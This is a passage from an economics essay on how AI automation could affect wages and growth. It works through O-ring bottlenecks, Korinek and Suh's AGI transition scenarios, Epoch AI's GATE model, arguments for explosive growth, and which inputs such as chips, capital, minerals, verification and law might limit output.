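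Automation's effect on a job also depends on which tasks it removes, so two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks can change in opposite ways. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on the expertise that the remaining tasks require. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work requires more skill, so pay may rise while fewer people qualify. Employment may rise and pay fall if software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, because more people can do the rest.

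### Working around the bottleneck

Firms can ease a bottleneck by redesigning the product or the job so that they need less of the scarce task. Waymo did this with cars that can stop and wait for a remote assistant's advice. In notes on weak links, the economists' podcast Empiricrafting concludes that substitution and reorganisation matter much more than O-ring limits in the economy as a whole.

Reorganisation can also make progress uneven. In the model of Demirer, Horton and colleagues, a slight improvement in AI can lead a firm to reorganise its work, causing a jump in productivity. For example, if an employee checks an AI's output after each of five steps, at $10 a check, review costs $50. Once the AI is reliable enough to complete all five steps before a single check, review costs fall to $10, even if the AI has improved only slightly.

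In the economy-wide formula, easier redesign means a higher σ. If σ were 0.75 instead of 0.3, free and unlimited AI for all computer-based work would multiply output by 3.4 instead of raising it by a little under a fifth, even if displaced workers stayed idle.

Jones and Tonetti answer this well for past technologies by defining tasks broadly, so that tilling the soil by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor counts as the same task. Their historical figures therefore already count many redesigns as better machines. Firms could also reorganise in the studies that estimate how easily capital replaces labour, and the estimated elasticities are still below one. A review of this research suggests 0.3, and newer papers find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because these estimates also reflect firms moving tasks from people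 to machines.

This record may be a poor guide to a technology that can learn almost any task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to the importance economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts that there will be bottlenecks but doubts that people will be among them for long. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Energy or some other input would then limit growth, and the elasticity between human and automated tasks would hardly matter.

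The model can produce a similar result if automation is fast enough, so the dispute is mainly about speed. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks, such as running a kindergarten or rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. Reaching 1% by 2030 would require that share to shrink by about a third every year. In the computer industry, which has automated fastest, it shrank by about 4% a year. AI's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41% in 13 months, so its abilities can improve that fast. But firms also have to put those abilities to use, and for physical work they have to build the machines.

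## Models of full automation: wages, growth and the inputs that stay scarce

Building those machines takes investment. If automation advances faster than investment, wages can fall even while there are still many tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this race in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI means AI that can do every task people can.

### A frontier that moves up

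Korinek and Suh divide work into pieces far smaller than the tasks in O\*NET. Teaching economics includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. Korinek and Suh rank these pieces by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every piece below a frontier that rises as computing power grows, and only people can do those above it. New occupations only recombine existing pieces, as prompt engineering does with writing, reading and evaluating.

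Let Φ be the share of tasks below the frontier, *K* the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *A* the level of technology. One unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. As long as labour is the scarcer of the two, firms use people only above the frontier, and output is

*Y* = *A* [*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + *L*^((σ − 1)/σ) (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, the value in their simulations, this becomes

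*Y* = *A* / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*)

and the wage is

*w* = (1 − Φ)² *Y*² / (*A* × *L*²)

Automation pulls the wage in two directions. Output rises when plentiful capital replaces scarce labour, which makes workers more valuable. But the same workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which makes each of them less valuable there. With one unit of labour and *A* = 1, the formulas give:

| Share of tasks automated | Output with 4 units of capital | Wage with 4 units | Wage with 20 units |
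|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With four units of capital, the wage peaks when machines can do 55% of tasks and falls back to 1 by 80%, even though only people can do the remaining fifth. At that point each human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital, so another worker is worth no more than another machine. The two amounts are equal when Φ/(1 − Φ) equals *K*/*L*, whatever the elasticity. More capital delays the fall in wages but can make it steeper. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital and an elasticity of 0.2, wages drop by about 85% once machines can do roughly 83% of tasks.

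At full automation, a worker competes with a machine on every task, so the wage equals *A* no matter how much capital the economy has.

### Does the tail run out?

What happens in the long run depends on the most complex tasks. Korinek and Suh first suppose that human tasks have no upper limit of complexity. In their version of this case, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, and the percentage is lower if the tail of very complex tasks is thick. Wages then depend on whether capital can keep up. Its long-run growth can't exceed

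(output per unit of capital − discount rate − depreciation) / reluctance to postpone consumption

(0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18% a year

With these values, their results imply the following:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | none, after a fall to *A* |

Up to 9%, faster automation raises wages because there is capital waiting for new uses. Beyond 9%, capital becomes the bottleneck. Output still grows by 18% a year but wages grow more slowly, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (Korinek and Suh write that it converges to one in this range, but their own growth rates imply the opposite.)

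They also note that the computing power behind leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, wages avoid the collapse only if each tenfold increase in computing power lets machines take over no more than about 26% of the remaining tasks.

If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, for instance because the brain's computing power is finite, automation eventually reaches that limit and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this case, the case with no limit, and a mixture of the two. They take their dates from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

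| Scenario | Full automation | Wages | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | Rise almost as fast as output | About 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | 18% a year after the collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | The same, but sooner |
| Bout of automation | Never | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 | Varies |

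In the last scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of others. Labour becomes scarce again once investment has caught up.

The simulations start with machines doing 61% of tasks, which Korinek and Suh chose to match a labour share of 66%. With the starting amount of capital, the wage would peak when 58% of tasks are automated, so in this model further automation already lowers wages unless capital keeps growing. In the collapse, the wage falls from 1.40 at the start to *A*, which is 0.5, a drop of 64%.

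### GATE: automation that pays for itself

Korinek and Suh let the frontier advance at a fixed pace. In *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, investment moves it, in a loop:

1. The world spends part of its output on chips, chip design and better algorithms. The result is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
2. Developers use some of it to train AI. More training compute means that AI can do a larger share of tasks.
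3. The rest runs "digital workers", who produce output together with people and ordinary capital. Part of that output pays for the next round.

In Epoch AI's model, the share of tasks automated rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. On the default settings, the share starts at 10% and reaches 100% at 10^36.5 operations. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points, even near full automation. Epoch AI has little evidence for this pattern. Its figure for full automation comes from estimates based on the human brain and evolution, and the plausible range runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations.

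Harder tasks cost more to run. At 2025 efficiency, a digital worker for the easiest tasks needs a tenth of a cent's worth of chips, while one for the hardest needs $1 million worth. Better software alone could lower the $1 million to $100 if it reached the default limit of a 10,000-fold improvement.

In the model, digital workers become cheaper and more numerous, but they never do a task better than a person could. Once they can do every task, further training has no value. The model therefore gives little guidance on the years after full automation. Its authors expect growth in models of this type to level off in those years, and they would like to test that by adding AI's effect on research outside computing.

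The results are extreme. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. A short calculation shows why. In the model,

output = technology × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

and labour combines all tasks with an elasticity of about 0.6. Suppose AI labour is abundant on every automated task and people move to the others. Going from 10% to 30% automated then raises output by 51% before anyone builds a factory. Spread over two years, this is 23% a year. Spread over twenty, it is 2%. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be 26%, still enough for 12% a year over two years. The speed of automation therefore matters more than the elasticity.

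The speed in the model comes from investment by a benevolent planner who knows from the start that every task can be automated. With the world's workers earning about $50 trillion a year, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, compared with the roughly $200 billion that the large AI companies spent in 2024.

Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model. They cut the returns to research, assumed investors faced a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and prevented displaced workers from switching tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year once 40% of tasks were automated, and they concluded that bottlenecks are weaker than sceptics think.

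Their test kept two generous assumptions, a straight line to full automation and a production formula in which enough digital workers can make up for any shortage of buildings and machines. If labour and capital were as hard to substitute for each other as tasks are in Korinek and Suh's model (an elasticity of 0.5), adding unlimited digital workers to today's capital would raise output at most 2.9-fold.

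Potlogea and Ho themselves call the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In *GATE* (2025), its announcement of the model, Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description, and it states in the documentation that they aren't its own forecasts. This caution is sensible because the model's planner invests over 100 times as much in its first year as companies invested the year before.

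### The case for explosive growth

Economists in this debate usually call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, output would double every 2.6 years instead of every 23.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, start from the fact that output can be spent on more AI workers but can't quickly increase the number of human workers. This matters because of increasing returns. Each factory needs its own machines and staff, but any number of factories can use the same idea, so if the world doubles its machines and workers and the additional workers also produce better ideas, output more than doubles. Richer countries don't have more children, so the extra output doesn't lead to more human workers, but it can be spent on more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas.

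Explosive growth doesn't strictly require new ideas. Under the production formula in *GATE*, output after full automation grows by 30% a year if the AI workforce grows by 50% a year and other capital stays constant. If other capital grows by 10% a year, the same output growth requires the AI workforce to grow by only 42% a year.

With ideas, growth can accelerate without limit. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh find that output heads for infinity once

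Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1

where Γ is the automated share of research and θ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. Suppose θ is −1, so that doubling the level of technology cuts the growth a given research effort brings to a quarter. If machines do half of all research, the threshold is 75% of production. Wages rise too, even for workers who compete with machines, because their pay equals *A* and *A* is growing. But the proof uses an elasticity of one, which removes most of the force of weak links.

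Erdil and Besiroglu also review the objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and consider explosive growth plausible but far from certain. Potlogea and Ho reach a similar position from their simulations and reject high confidence on either side. They note that some critics find their model not cautious enough because it leaves out robots, slow adoption and market power. Others find it too cautious because AI in the model can't speed up its own development without more chips, or improve technology in the rest of the economy.

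### Delays and ceilings

The dispute is largely about which inputs would limit growth once AI can do what people do. A scarce input delays growth if spending can eventually increase its supply, but it caps output if its supply is fixed and it has no substitute.

**Chips and power.** A study of 635 projects cited in *GATE* found that chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. About 30% of AI chips fail or wear out each year. The model therefore makes rapid expansion expensive. On its default settings, increasing the stock of computing power by half within a year costs nearly four times as much per chip as expanding slowly, and doubling it costs ten times as much. When a large block of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, Korinek and Suh expect chips to earn unusually high returns until firms have built enough of them.

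These factors only delay automation. The heat that computers give off also limits total compute, but even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of that limit, which assumes present world energy use and much more efficient chips, is several million times the compute available for running AI in 2025. The time it takes to move data between chips may be a nearer limit, and could severely restrict training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. On the model's default settings, full automation requires a training run of about 10^30 operations even with the maximum help from better software and longer reasoning, so this limit could take effect shortly before full automation.

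**Physical capital and robots.** The world has about $450 trillion of capital and produces about $110 trillion a year, of which $29 trillion goes to replacing capital that wears out. Even if people consumed nothing, the capital stock could grow by only 18% a year, so growth of 30% can't last unless output first rises a lot relative to capital. AI might achieve this by running factories around the clock or designing cheaper machines. Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18% assumes that capital produces output worth half its value every year. At the present world ratio of 24%, their formula gives 5%. Physical capital thus limits the pace of growth but not its eventual level. *GATE* includes this limit, but not the need for robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model's digital workers can replace people in any task that doesn't require a body.

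**Materials and land.** Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. With this input, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the return on capital after about 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario. Each new machine has fewer minerals to work with, so further saving eventually stops being worthwhile, while automation continues. Output levels off unless technology improves.

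How much minerals limit output depends on how easily other inputs can replace them. In their formula, 100 times as much of every input except minerals still yields 63 times the output. If minerals were as hard to replace as tasks are, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could rise at most tenfold. Recycling and new materials would raise that limit.

**Experiments and trials.** The Swedish mammography researchers had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings, and greater intelligence would not have shortened the wait. Suppose developing a treatment takes ten years, six of them spent observing patients. If AI does the other four years' work 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over six years. Researchers can run many trials at once, and better AI may choose more promising ones, so the waiting delays progress but doesn't stop it. The delay is long when each trial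 depends on the result of the last. Experiments slow AI research in the same way, but most of them are much shorter.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini and co-authors, human checking becomes the scarce input. If people had to review all office work as thoroughly as in GDPval, total office output could not reach four times its present level, even if AI were perfect and free. The number of people able to check may also shrink as AI takes over the work, because people usually learn to judge work by doing it.

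This ceiling applies only while people insist on full checks. Vara's system raises it a great deal by monitoring a screening site's overall results instead of every scan. Using the output unchecked also raises it a great deal, but lets more errors through. I expect firms to choose cheaper checks or none wherever mistakes are tolerable, so verification will probably remain a limit mainly in work like medicine, law and engineering.

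**Law.** US public insurers pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and only people may serve as judges or lawmakers. A task that the law permanently reserves for people has the same economic effect as one that machines can't do. Korinek and Suh calculate what a government would do if it cared only about wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would leave automation alone for 14 years and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. Pressure to drop the rule would grow with the lost output, so many such laws will probably only delay automation.

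**Services people want from a person.** Some customers value having a person provide a service, as with a priest. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs". Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising even after machines could do everything. They would also cap output, but the cap could be high. If people kept 5% of tasks forever and displaced workers moved to them, output could still rise 400-fold under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5. These jobs might not protect wages forever, since robots could become hard to tell from people.

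### Choosing a model without a precedent

No economy has ever automated its last human tasks, so economists have to judge these models by indirect evidence.

Economists can calibrate these models on earlier automation, but they have no agreed measure of the share of tasks already automated. *GATE* starts with 10% of tasks automated, Korinek and Suh start with 61%, and Jones and Tonetti's estimates reach 81% for 2023. Each figure fits its own model, so a result such as "20% growth at 30% automation" means little outside the model it comes from. We also can't tell from past data whether or when the tasks left to people will run out. Jones and Tonetti's data fit a steady shrinkage in those tasks, which resembles the business-as-usual scenario, but the data would look the same if the tasks ran out in 2040.

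Expert surveys cover the future directly, but the answers are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For the full automation of labour it was 2116, which was 48 years earlier. Slow adoption can explain part of the 69-year gap, but changing the wording of a question can also move answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey also predates the agents that now finish week-long software tasks.

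Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, as military planners do, and deciding in advance which events should trigger a reassessment. One such event is AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. By METR's latest estimate, agents are close to doing this.

Labour's share of income is another possible trigger, because it soon differs sharply between Korinek and Suh's scenarios. If capital grows by 2% a year, the share falls under their formula from 66% to 64% after five years of business as usual, but to 47% after five years of the baseline AGI scenario. The share has changed much more slowly in the past, and was still 58% in 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's figures for US private business.

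Pay is a worse signal because it can rise while labour's share of income falls. In the example with 20 units of capital, the wage rises from 5.0 to 7.7 as automation goes from 60% to 80% of tasks, while labour's share drops from 90% to 56%. Total employment can also mislead, as it hid the losses among early-career workers in the Stanford lab's June 2026 data.

Wages collapse early in both the aggressive AGI scenario and the bout of automation, but they recover only in the second. If labour's share fell suddenly, it would be several years before workers and governments could tell from income statistics which scenario they were in.
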